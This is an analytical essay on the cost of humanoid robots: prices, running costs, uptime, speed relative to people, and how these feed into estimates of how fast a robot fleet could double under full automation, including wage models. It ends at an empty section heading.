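The cheapest humanoids are small, and most of them have no working hands. The table compares Tesla's Optimus, which is not yet on sale, with four humanoids that people can buy or order. The figures for the R1 come from Unitree's price list, and those for the G1 come from a purchase record at MIT. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes the NEO, a household robot from 1X, and the reseller RobotsAsia's page *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot* covers the H2. The dimensions for Optimus come from MeteoWeb's *L'esercito dei cloni è pronto* (2026), and its price target comes from International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026).

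| Robot | Height and weight | Price | Hands and load |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Unitree R1 | 123 cm, 29 kg | $5,900 | No working hands |
| Unitree G1, education version | 132 cm, 35 kg | $60,000 | Three-fingered hands |
| 1X NEO | 168 cm, 30 kg | $20,000 | Has hands; carries 25 kg |
| Unitree H2 | 182 cm, 70 kg | $29,900 in China, $40,900 abroad | No fingers in the basic version; handles 7 kg |
| Tesla Optimus | 173 cm, 57 kg | $20,000–30,000 (target) | Each hand can move in 22 independent ways |

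The R1 is about as tall as a seven-year-old, so it could not reach many of the shelves and machines that an adult uses. A larger robot needs stronger motors. The Californian startup Rotaku sells a 90 cm humanoid for $2,999 and a 130 cm one for more than three times as much, $9,899, according to New Atlas' *Affordable humanoid robot aims for the teaching hands of developers*.

Hands usually cost extra. All 31 of the basic H2's powered joints are in its arms, legs, waist and neck, so it has no powered fingers. Unitree offers dexterous hands for the R1 only as an option on the education version. A newer R1 with two arms and a battery that lasts about an hour and a half starts at $3,930, and CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) reports that buyers can fit it with two-, three- or five-fingered hands.

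A buyer who wants to put a robot to use may pay several times the list price. Unitree's basic G1 starts at 85,000 yuan, or about $12,500. At the start of 2025, the company was showing a version with three-fingered hands for $16,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. MIT was quoted $60,000 for a G1 with three-fingered hands. Much of the difference must come from things other than the hands, because MIT chose the education version, which is more powerful and lets researchers write their own software. The H2 with the equivalent developer kit costs $68,900.

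Average selling prices account for such extras, but they mix robots of every size. In 2025, Unitree took in 868 million yuan from humanoids and shipped more than 5,500 of them, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). That comes to at most 158,000 yuan each, about 5% below the average that Gasgoo gives. Leju, another Chinese maker, sold its Kuavo humanoids for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, or about $45,000.

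Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Chinese company, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in nearly two billion yuan. Its average price was therefore at most about $31,000, and lower if any of the revenue came from other products.

None of these robots can yet replace a worker. Researchers and educators are still the largest source of Unitree's humanoid revenue. When The Wall Street Journal tested the NEO for a day in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task. Prices in 2026 therefore show roughly what a robot body costs, but a robot that could do a worker's job might need better parts.

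### The figures in the estimates

Forethought took its range of $30,000 to $150,000 from Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024). The range is an estimate of manufacturing cost, which is the right kind of figure for a doubling estimate. But it dates from early 2024, more than a year before Forethought used it, and manufacturing cost had fallen by 40% in the year before the estimate.

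Goldman Sachs put the cost of low-end robots at $30,000 and that of the most advanced ones at $150,000. A robot that matches a person would presumably be near the top of that range, so Forethought's figure of $100,000 was sensible at the time. Binder's figure of $30,000, by contrast, assumes mass production.

Later evidence favours the lower figure, at least for the body. Bank of America expected the parts for a typical humanoid to cost about $35,000 by the end of 2025 if most came from China, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. A complete H2 now sells in China for less than that. If Unitree makes its average margin on the H2, the robot costs about $11,000 to produce.

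Good hands would add to this cost. Motors and joints account for more than half the cost of building a humanoid, according to the investment bank William Blair, and hands need a lot of them. Denain and Rivière count roughly 50 motorised units in each of Optimus's current hands. In his cost estimate, Todd doubles the price of a robot in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. The same doubling would bring the H2's supposed production cost to about $22,000.

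That makes $30,000 a reasonable estimate for a full-size robot with good hands, if engineers can make such hands work well and last. $100,000 looks cautious. The weakest part of the estimate is the margin on the H2, Unitree's newest full-size robot, which may be lower than the margin on its smaller robots.

Carmakers' forecasts are similar, though these companies stand to profit from robots. Elon Musk said in November 2026 that Optimus would at first cost about as much to produce as a car, and that the cost would later fall from about $30,000 to $20,000. He also said Tesla would lease the robots instead of selling them, according to the Russian article *Себестоимость Tesla Optimus планируют снизить до $20 000* (2026). The Chinese carmaker XPeng expects its IRON humanoid to sell for about the average price of an electric car in 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Китайският техногигант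 XPeng пуска хуманоиден робот, който ще струва колкото електромобил*.

### Industrial arms and installation

Shulman's $50,000 was the price of an industrial robot, typically a fixed arm. Before an arm can work, someone must fit it with a gripper or a welding torch, make the area around it safe, arrange for parts to arrive in the right place, and program its movements. The installed cost can therefore be much higher than the price of the arm.

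Suppose this work triples the cost of a $50,000 arm, to $150,000. If the arm does $200,000 of work a year, the low end of Shulman's range, its payback time rises from three months to nine.

Full automation would remove part of that cost. AI could write the programs and plan the layout, but robots would still have to make the grippers, fences and conveyors. If engineers' time made up half of the extra $100,000 and AI did that work for almost nothing, the installed cost would fall to $100,000 and the payback time to six months.

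Humanoids should need less equipment because they can use tools and workplaces that people already have, but they still need some. MIT's G1 came with a frame to hang it from, but without the straps to attach it. Setup also includes training. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, includes all training in its projected cost of $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced humanoid.

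### Lifetime, maintenance and electricity

In his notes, Todd calculates the hourly cost of a $10,000 robot, a price he expected only after production had grown a thousandfold. If the robot works day and night for three years, it runs for 26,280 hours, so the hardware costs 38 cents an hour, which he rounds to 40. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds another 38 cents. Tesla's Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds three cents. The total is about 80 cents an hour, excluding the cost of computing.

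The three-year life is a guess. 1X gives the NEO a three-year warranty, but a household robot works much less than one in a factory. If a NEO ran for four hours a day, it would work 4,380 hours in three years, a sixth of the hours Todd assumes. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) also reports that Tesla still has to improve some of Optimus's components so that the robot doesn't wear out after a short period of use.

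Maintenance costs are just as uncertain. Todd reasons that a car can easily need 10% of its price in maintenance each year, and that a robot is more complex and works more. Because he ties maintenance to the purchase price, any markup on the robot also raises its estimated maintenance cost. That is reasonable for a customer who buys spare parts at the maker's prices, but an owner who made the parts would pay less.

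Electricity adds little to the cost of a robot. The NEO's 0.75 kilowatt-hour battery lasts about four hours, so the robot draws less than 0.2 kilowatts on average. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes about one kilowatt, and even that costs only ten cents an hour.

### Computing

AI control was by far the largest cost in Todd's calculation, at up to $10 an hour. He based this on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a language model reads and writes. He estimated that a person can take in or produce about 300 tokens of text a minute, and allowed ten times as many for video or checking the model's work. That makes 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $10 in January 2025 with o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model.

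Todd also expected algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year. If they have kept to that pace, the same control would cost about $1.50 an hour in October 2026.

Binder's figures give a lower cost. He puts the rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at $2.50 an hour, so a server with eight of them rents for $20 an hour. At the middle estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, the server could run about 30 robots at once, for 67 cents an hour each. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so the hourly cost per robot could be anywhere from less than a cent to $67.

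The two middle figures are within about a factor of two of each other, but nobody knows how much computing power a robot would need to do a worker's job. The robot may come with some of that power built in. RobotsAsia lists the H2 with a chip that can do about two million billion operations a second, twice the middle estimate for a brain. But chip makers often quote such figures for very simple arithmetic, so the comparison is rough.

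A growing fleet also needs more servers. Binder's $425,000 server can replace about 130 people working ordinary hours, so it costs about $3,300 per worker replaced. A $30,000 robot body that replaces four workers adds $7,500 per worker. The total is about $10,800 per worker, while employing that worker costs about $70,000 a year in Binder's model.

### The full cost of an hour

The table uses these inputs to compare the H2, a robot on sale now, with a hypothetical future robot that costs $30,000 and could replace a worker. The H2 figures are for the basic version at its price outside China. Both robots work 6,000 hours a year for three years, need maintenance costing a third of their price each year, draw one kilowatt, and use 67 cents of computing an hour.

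| Cost per hour | Todd's $10,000 robot | Unitree H2 | $30,000 worker substitute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $2.27 | $1.67 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $2.27 | $1.67 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Computing | Up to $10 at first | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Total | About $0.80 plus computing | About $5.30 | About $4.10 |

The H2 costs far less per hour than the $30 that Binder allows for an hour of human work, but it can't yet do the same work. It would cost about $8.40 an hour with the developer kit, and the basic version would cost about $9.90 an hour if it wore out after one year instead of three. The worker substitute would cost about $13.40 an hour if AI control still cost $10.

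Other forecasts fall on either side of these totals. William Blair expects operating costs to drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s, while Roland Berger projects about $2. On the assumptions used here, a $20,000 robot working around the clock would cost about $2.30 an hour, close to Roland Berger's figure.

The full hourly cost is useful for deciding whether a robot is cheaper than a worker, but subtracting it in a payback calculation would count the hardware twice, because the hardware's price is already the sum to be earned back. For the $30,000 worker substitute, costs other than hardware come to about $14,600 a year. If the robot does $30 of work an hour, it produces $180,000 a year, and subtracting those costs lengthens its payback time only from 2.0 months to 2.2.

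## How much work a robot does in a year, and how the result depends on it

The $30,000 worker substitute pays for itself in about two months because it works 6,000 hours a year at a person's speed, doing $180,000 of work. If it worked half those hours at half that speed, it would do $45,000 of work a year, and payback would take eight months even with no running costs.

The value of a year's work depends on how many hours the robot works, how fast it works, and what people would earn for the same work:

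annual output value = 8,760 hours × uptime × relative speed × hourly wage.

Uptime is the share of all hours in which the robot does useful work. Relative speed is its output per working hour as a fraction of a person's at the same task. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year has an uptime of 46%. At half a person's speed, it does what a person would do in 2,000 hours, which is roughly one full-time job. If that job pays $20 an hour, the robot does $40,000 of work a year.

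The formula does not include the range of tasks a robot can do, which determines how many jobs robots can take and how much work people must still do.

The table splits the published estimates into these parts. The hourly wages, $25 in Shulman's first estimate and $20 in Forethought's, are based on an assumed full-time working year of 2,000 hours.

| Calculation | Hours worked a year | Relative speed | Hourly wage | Annual output value |
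|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shulman, 2023 | About 8,000 | 1–2 | $25 | $200,000–400,000 |
| Forethought | About 6,000 | 2 | $20 | $240,000 |
| Binder | 8,760 | 1 | $30 | $262,800 |
| Half-speed example | 4,000 | 0.5 | $20 | $40,000 |

Forethought's robot does the work of six average full-time workers, Binder's does the work of a little over four, and the half-speed robot replaces one.

### Working hours

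Forethought's factor of three for day-and-night work corresponds to an uptime of 68%, and recharging limits one current humanoid to about the same level. Digit 4, made by the American company Agility, works two hours for every hour it charges, so it can work at most 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. That would allow nearly 8,000 hours a year, close to the round-the-clock work that Binder assumes. Both charging figures come only from the maker, and the yearly totals don't allow for repairs or time spent waiting for work.

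Robots in actual workplaces have worked far fewer hours. In 2025 the Californian company Figure tested its Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, with more than 1,250 hours of work and 90,000 parts loaded over 11 months. Torka gives the same figures on behalf of BMW, the customer, in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*.

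A full year of those shifts would come to 2,600 hours, only 1.3 times a full-time worker's year. The project logged 1,250 hours, less than half of that. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported two robots at the plant, so each may have worked only about 625 hours. Even if the robots worked at a person's full speed for all 1,250 hours and replaced labour costing $30 an hour, their work was worth only $37,500.

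But this is weak evidence about a fully automated factory. BMW's trial followed a schedule made for people, and a plant without people would have no reason to stop at night. Breakdowns would matter more in such a plant. Figure says the forearm failed most often, because its wrist motors and electronics are packed into a tight space that is hard to cool, but doesn't say how much working time the robots lost to these failures.

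Digit had moved over 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, by November 2025, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports the same count from GXO, the warehouse operator. This record is harder to interpret because neither company gives the hours worked. They signed their commercial agreement in June 2024, and if the count starts then, the average is about 270 totes per weekday. A person who took 20 seconds per tote would move that many in an hour and a half.

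Agility also says that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for all customers combined, about as much as 33 people work in a year. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Agility took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, none of it from selling robots, and had three robots at its main customer. If those three earned all of that revenue, each would have brought in about $116,000 a year. The average would be lower if robots elsewhere earned some of it. Even $116,000 is less than half of what Forethought and Binder assume, though customers may be paying less than the work is worth.

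Many humanoids do no productive work. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were used for entertainment.

A workstation can also run without a break while each robot at it spends most of its time idle. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels. They kept going for about 110 hours and sorted more than 130,000 (Choi, 2026, *Silicon Valley test pits human against robot*). Whenever one robot left to recharge, another took its place. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, counted four robots. If they shared the work equally, each worked six hours a day. At that rate a robot would work about 2,200 hours a year, little more than a person. Figure may have kept more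 spares than it needed, but a doubling estimate should include every robot needed to keep a station running, because a factory has to build them all.

### Speed compared with people

The parcel livestream also produced the best published result for speed. In a ten-hour contest, a human intern sorted 12,924 parcels and Figure's robots sorted 12,734, or 1.5% fewer. But the intern stopped for water, toilet visits and a meal. If those breaks took an hour, the robots sorted at about 89% of the intern's speed while working.

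Figure chose the task and ran the contest at its own headquarters. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures" over the first 30,000 parcels (humanoid.guide, *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*), but no outside body has published an error count. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, warns that people read more into a humanoid's movements than into the same movements by a robot arm. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a large gap between such demonstrations and reliable, repeated work.

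Results from factory work are lower. In January 2026 the Chinese maker UBTech said that its Walker S2 humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027 (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, Irish Times, 2026). These figures come only from the maker, but a company trying to sell robots has little reason to understate what they can do. If the percentages already account for charging time, the robots' speed while working is higher.

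The humanoids that load parts at the Chinese bearing maker work at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed, which is within UBTech's range. BMW began trying a newer Figure robot at Spartanburg in 2026, using it to sort parts for assembly workers. Ulrich Wieland, the BMW vice president in charge of logistics there, gave no percentage but told reporters in June that the robots were "still slower than humans", though advancing fast, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

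In its 2025 trial at BMW, Figure needed the robot to load three parts per cycle and finish each cycle within 84 seconds. The robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, an average of about one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56% of the required pace. It may have spent some of that time waiting for the welding arms or the next car, so it wasn't necessarily too slow. Figure also aimed for the robot to place parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human help during a shift. Figure hasn't said how close it came to these targets.

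| Deployment | Work done | Speed compared with people | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Not published | Maker and customer |
| Digit at GXO, to November 2025 | 100,000 totes, hours unknown | Not published | Maker and customer |
| Walker S2, January 2026 | Stacking boxes, checking quality | 30–50% | Maker only |
| Humanoids at a bearing factory, 2026 | Loading parts | About 40% | Press |
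| Figure 03 sorting contest, May 2026 | 12,734 parcels in ten hours | 98.5% of the total, perhaps 89% per working hour | Maker's public livestream |

None of these robots comes close to the relative speed of 2 that Forethought assumes. Davidson and Hadshar cite pay of $13 to $26 an hour for labourers in the United States, which also suggests a smaller gap between the best workers and the average. The top of that range is only 1.3 times the $20 average they use, though pay may understate how much the best workers produce.

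Even if a robot could work twice as fast, many workplaces wouldn't benefit. A robot that loaded BMW's fixture in half the time would have to wait for the welding arms unless the whole line sped up. AI might speed up whole lines: Forethought estimates that the top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and expects AI to help other firms catch up through better planning. Doubling a robot's output is therefore more plausible in a reorganised factory than at a single existing workstation.

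The estimates assume much better control than robots have today, so today's speeds don't refute them. A robot that now works at 40% of a person's speed would have to become 2.5 times as fast to match Binder's assumption and five times as fast to match Forethought's.

Robots can make up for some of their lost speed by working long hours. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that 80% of human efficiency might be enough for factories, since robots need no breaks or holidays. At that speed, a robot that worked all the hours Digit 4's charging allows would do the work of 2.3 full-time employees.

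### The wage of the work replaced

Either Binder's $30 an hour or Forethought's $20 could be right for a given job, and using $30 instead of $20 shortens the payback time by a third. Today's humanoids mostly lift, sort and carry, which is some of the lower-paid work in a factory.

Another machine may also do the job more cheaply than a person or a humanoid, and then the wage overstates what the robot's work is worth. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told The New York Times that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate tasks such as sorting parts, as The Star reports. At Hyundai's car factory in Georgia, flat robots on wheels slide under finished cars, lift them and carry them to testing. A humanoid could in principle drive the cars there, as workers do at most plants, but with the flat robots available, Hyundai wouldn't pay a driver's wage for that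 work. Wages would also fall as robots multiplied.

### From yearly work to doubling time

The next table shows how much hours and speed matter for a $100,000 robot that lasts three years and does work that pays people $20 an hour. The owner reinvests all the earnings, new robots start at once, and there are no running costs.

| Relative speed | 2,000 hours a year | 4,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 8,760 hours |
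|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | Shrinks | Shrinks | 26 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | Shrinks | 10.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | Shrinks | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 7.8 months |
| 100% | 10.4 years | 1.5 years | 9.6 months | 5.9 months |
| 200% | 1.5 years | 6.6 months | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |

A half-speed robot that works 4,000 hours a year does $40,000 of work, or 40% of its price. A third of the fleet wears out every year, so the fleet grows by only about 7% a year and doubles in ten years. At 30% speed, each robot does $24,000 of work a year, which is too little to pay for its replacement after three years, and the fleet shrinks by about 9% a year. The fleet grows only if the robots' relative speed is above 42%.

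Small improvements make a large difference near that threshold. Raising the speed from 50% to 60% cuts the doubling time from 10.4 years to 4.7. For a robot that already matches a person and never stops, a gain of ten percentage points cuts it only from 5.9 months to 5.2. Modest differences in how well the first useful robots work could therefore explain much of the disagreement over whether doubling would take months or years.

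A lower price also shortens the doubling time. If the half-speed robot cost $30,000 instead of $100,000, its fleet would double in about eight months. Cheap robots could multiply quickly even if they were slow, provided they could do the necessary tasks.

The same calculation works with today's figures. A robot with UBTech's productivity that worked all the hours Digit 4's charging allows would do $35,000 to $58,000 of work a year at $20 an hour. At a price of $100,000, the fleet would take nearly three years to double at the top of that range and about 40 years at the bottom. At $30,000, it would double in five to ten months. These doubling times assume full automation. Today's robots can't do most of the work of building robots, so a fleet couldn't copy itself this fast now.

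Running costs raise the threshold. If maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, as Todd assumes, the $100,000 half-speed robot nets less than $7,000 a year, and a fleet of them shrinks by almost a quarter each year. A fleet of the $30,000 version still doubles in about a year.

### When people must still do some of the work

If each robot takes twice as long over a task, the owner can make up for it by using twice as many, but this costs more and lengthens the doubling time. If all the robots lack a skill the work requires, adding more doesn't help. People must keep doing that part of the work, and the supply of people then limits how far output can grow.

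Binder argues that this limit is loose. Suppose production consists of 20 tasks that take equally long, and robots learn 19 of them. People who used to spread their time over all 20 tasks can now spend all of it on the last one, so the same workforce can support up to 20 times as much output. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take a little over four years if output doubled every year. In general, if people must still do a share h of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/h.

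| Share of the work people must do | How much output can grow | Doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |

The robot fleet can double many more times than output can, because it starts so small. Once output has grown 20-fold, robots are doing 19 times as much work as people did at the start. If a billion people did all the work at the start, and each robot can do one person's job, that takes 19 billion robots. A fleet of one million would have to double about 14 times to reach that size. So even if robots couldn't do one task in 20, the fleet's first doublings wouldn't slow, as long as enough people moved to that task.

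Binder adds that by the time output has grown 20-fold, engineers will probably have found ways to automate the last tasks. He also argues that an economy building machines needs only tasks such as construction, machining and assembly, so its growth doesn't depend on whether robots can replace doctors or babysitters. AI could also help the remaining workers. Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises each of them in real time, and estimates that this could make the average worker about twice as productive. With one task in 20 left to people, doubling their productivity would raise the limit from 20-fold to 40-fold.

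The assumption that the last tasks will be automated in time is weak. Companies automate easy tasks first, so the remaining 5% would be work that every earlier attempt had failed to automate. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to end up with the tasks at which they keep a strong advantage. Once output reaches the limit, each further doubling requires halving the share of work that people do, from 5% to 2.5%, then to 1.25%. To keep output doubling every year, engineers would have to halve that share every year, and each time the remaining work would probably be harder to automate. If each halving took five years, output would also take five years to double.

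The 20-fold figure also assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If that task were precision toolmaking and only one worker in five could learn it, output could grow only fourfold, or two doublings. If only the existing toolmakers could do it, output couldn't grow at all until robots learned it or the toolmakers became more productive.

Robots' mistakes can leave people with more work than a list of tasks suggests. Digit moved GXO's totes with about 98% accuracy, according to figures from Agility in Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*. Suppose a person has to sort out the other 2%, and each failure takes ten times as long as moving a tote by hand. People would then still do 20% as much work as before, and the same staff could handle only five times as many totes. With 99.9% accuracy, the limit would be 100 times as many. Neither Figure nor BMW has published how many times people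 had to step in at BMW, which would help show how close humanoids are to that level.

Binder's arithmetic seems right, so a few missing skills probably would not stop a robot build-out from starting. He is guessing that AI will master the last tasks by the time they matter. If he is wrong, the early doublings could still be fast, but there would be fewer of them.

### Whether hands are the obstacle

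Fine work with the hands is the skill robots are most likely to lack. Binder writes that "hardware is not the bottleneck" and expects better control to be enough, while Righetti points to the poor sense of touch in robot hands. If Binder is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Otherwise, engineers would first have to invent better hands and learn to manufacture them.

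A result Figure published in September 2026 supports Binder. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% when Figure trained the AI without its data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). If the robots were otherwise the same, adding that data raised their success rate about sixfold. Binder also points out that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But Figure was reporting on its own robots, and they still failed in 44% of trials at chores that most adults find easy.

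Better control may also take time and money. Companies train robots partly on recordings of people operating them remotely, and Forethought notes that data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. A centre in Liuzhou, China, plans to sell such data to factories, but three of its staff told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit (*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*).

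Robot makers' choices suggest that hands matter too. A person has to change the hands on UBTech's Walker robots between tasks, and the company hoped to solve this in 2026 with a multifunctional hand. Torka reports in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure added touch sensors and palm cameras to its newer robot at BMW to make the hands more precise. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the Optimus robot, told investors in July that the human hand seems more amazing as you study it more.

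*The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that two robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record, but that robots struggled to pick up beans with tweezers and to open jars. The sprint fits Binder's view that machines already have the necessary strength and speed. The difficulty with beans could support either side, because a robot might drop one through poor control or because it can't feel how hard it is squeezing.

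Binder also argues that robots won't need such good hands once engineers design the work for them. An engineer could mount a tool directly on a robot arm instead of having the robot grip a handle and pull a trigger. Sterling Anderson, chief product officer at General Motors, similarly thinks legs may be less useful than wheels in a car factory. Redesigning a process takes time, though, and the first robots would mostly have to work with equipment made for people. This argument is therefore stronger for the later doublings than for the first.

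Building robots may itself be a job that needs good hands, because each robot hand has dozens of motorised units to assemble. A reader who replied to Todd claimed, without giving data, that people still build comparably intricate machines by hand, that each robot would need careful calibration, and that mass production could take 20 years. If people had to assemble every robot's hands, the number of skilled assemblers would limit how many robots factories could make, however good the robots were at everything else.

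One way to test the two explanations is to have a person operate the robot's hands remotely. If that person can assemble a gearbox almost as fast as with their own hands, the robot's problem is control. If they are still five times slower, the problem is the robot's hands or the operator's link to them. Binder's examples of remote-controlled work don't show which explanation is right, because he doesn't say how long the operators took.

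## Why a payback in dollars is not a copying time

Even if robots had hands good enough for every job, a fleet might take much longer to double than one robot takes to earn its price. The argument that the two times are about equal has four premises:

1. A robot can do a worker's job.
2. Its work is worth the worker's wage.
3. That money buys another robot at today's price.
4. The wage and the price stay the same as the fleet grows.

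If all this is true and owners spend the earnings on robots, the fleet doubles in about one payback time. But better robots would establish only that a robot can do the job. The rest of the argument depends on today's wages and prices, which come from a world with few robots and a shortage of workers.

### Buying a robot and making one

Today's prices are a good enough guide to how fast a single owner can go from one robot to two. The owner can hire the robot out to sweep a warehouse and spend the pay on a second one. Sweeping produces no motors or steel, but it doesn't need to, because the owner can buy a robot that a factory has already made.

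Robot owners can't all double their robots by spending what the robots earn. If every robot swept warehouses, the owners would have a lot of money, but the factories would make no more robots than before.

Suppose there are 50,000 robots that each cost $100,000 and do $240,000 of work a year. Their work brings in $12 billion a year, enough to buy 120,000 more robots at that price. If the factories can make only 20,000 a year, the owners bid the price up to $600,000. The payback time rises from five months to two and a half years, but the fleet grows by 20,000 a year at either price.

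Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a computer chip earning back its price in 300 hours suggests a very short doubling time, provided that buyers can keep getting chips at that price or less. He expected a rapid expansion to make chips more expensive.

He told Patel that copying depends on the physical operations a machine carries out and how much they contribute to making more machines, not on the financial return. He started from the financial return, took out the labour costs that would no longer apply, and looked at what remained, such as raw materials, equipment and the hours robots spend building other robots.

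The financial return is only a starting point for estimating a copying time. It is a sensible one because wages and robot prices are easy to look up, and a robot's price includes the cost of thousands of inputs that nobody has counted one by one.

### How extra labour loses value

A worker's wage reflects how much one more worker adds to production, which depends on how many machines there are to work with. A simple model shows what happens when labour multiplies and physical capital (factories, machines and other equipment) does not. Let output be

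Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6,

where K is physical capital, L is labour and A stands for technology. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponent 0.6 is labour's share of income, which is close to the two-thirds that Korinek gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The value of one extra worker is 0.6 × Y/L, so it changes in proportion to (K/L)^0.4.

With ten times the labour and the same physical capital, output grows about fourfold. The value of an extra worker falls to 10^−0.4, or about 40%, of its former level, so the $240,000 that Forethought's robot earns in a year becomes about $96,000.

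| Labour compared with today | Output compared with today | Value of the robot's yearly work | Payback time at $100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | $182,000 | 6.6 months |
| 10 | 4.0 | $96,000 | 12.5 months |
| 100 | 15.8 | $38,000 | 2.6 years |

If a billion people now do all the work and each robot can replace six of them, reaching ten times today's labour would take 1.5 billion robots. A fleet of one million would add only 0.6% to the supply of labour and lower its value by about a quarter of a percent, so the economy-wide wage would hardly move for the first several doublings.

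The value of the robots' work could still fall early, because owners would concentrate many of them in the industries that make robots and robot parts, where the ratio of labour to machines could change quickly. AI could also expand the supply of manual labour before there were many robots. Shulman suggested to Patel that physical movements might be only 10% of the work people do now. If AI took over the thinking and directed former office workers through a phone and a headset, a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labour available.

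On the other hand, manual work might become more valuable at first. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at the start of a build-out, which would raise factory wages, and thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom. Today's wage could therefore understate the value of the first robots' work and greatly overstate it by the billionth robot.

The 40% figure also depends on how easily extra workers can make up for a lack of machines. The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 10% more equipment per worker. Most empirical estimates are well below one, according to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, so workers and machines are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

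With an elasticity of one half, and with K and L both measured relative to today, the production function becomes

Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6/L).

The value of an extra worker, again relative to today, is then (Y/L)² when K stays at 1. Ten times the labour raises output only 2.2 times, and the value of an extra worker falls to about 5%. A robot that earned $240,000 a year would then earn about $11,000 and need almost nine years to pay for itself. A fall of this size is roughly what one would expect in a factory where every machine already has an operator day and night, because another operator would have little to do. Robots and AI might find ways to get more out of the same machines, so the true figure could be higher than 5%, but 40% looks optimistic while the machines stay the same.

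Computing has already gone through something like this. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as people once did for a living, but, as Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours, nobody collects billions of times those people's wages. He estimated that each doubling of computing power has historically brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. At that rate, ten times the computing brings in 1.6 times the revenue, so each unit earns 16% of what it did before.

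Shulman blames the narrow range of tasks that computers could do. Extra arithmetic was worth less and less because the other inputs it needed didn't keep up. He expects the fraction to rise from a fifth to one or more as machines become able to replace people generally. That seems right if robots also build the factories and equipment that other robots need. In both versions of the model, if physical capital grows tenfold along with labour, the value of an extra worker doesn't fall.

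Some inputs may never keep up with growth in the number of robots. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that if production needs something scarce that investment can't quickly expand, extra labour will be worth less and less, possibly until wages barely cover the cost of keeping a worker alive. For a robot, the equivalent is work that no longer pays for its maintenance and replacement. Trammell and Korinek find that human wages could rise or fall under full automation, because output would soar while labour's share of it collapsed. The outcome depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources, and which inputs new technology makes more productive.

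### Robots would get cheaper too

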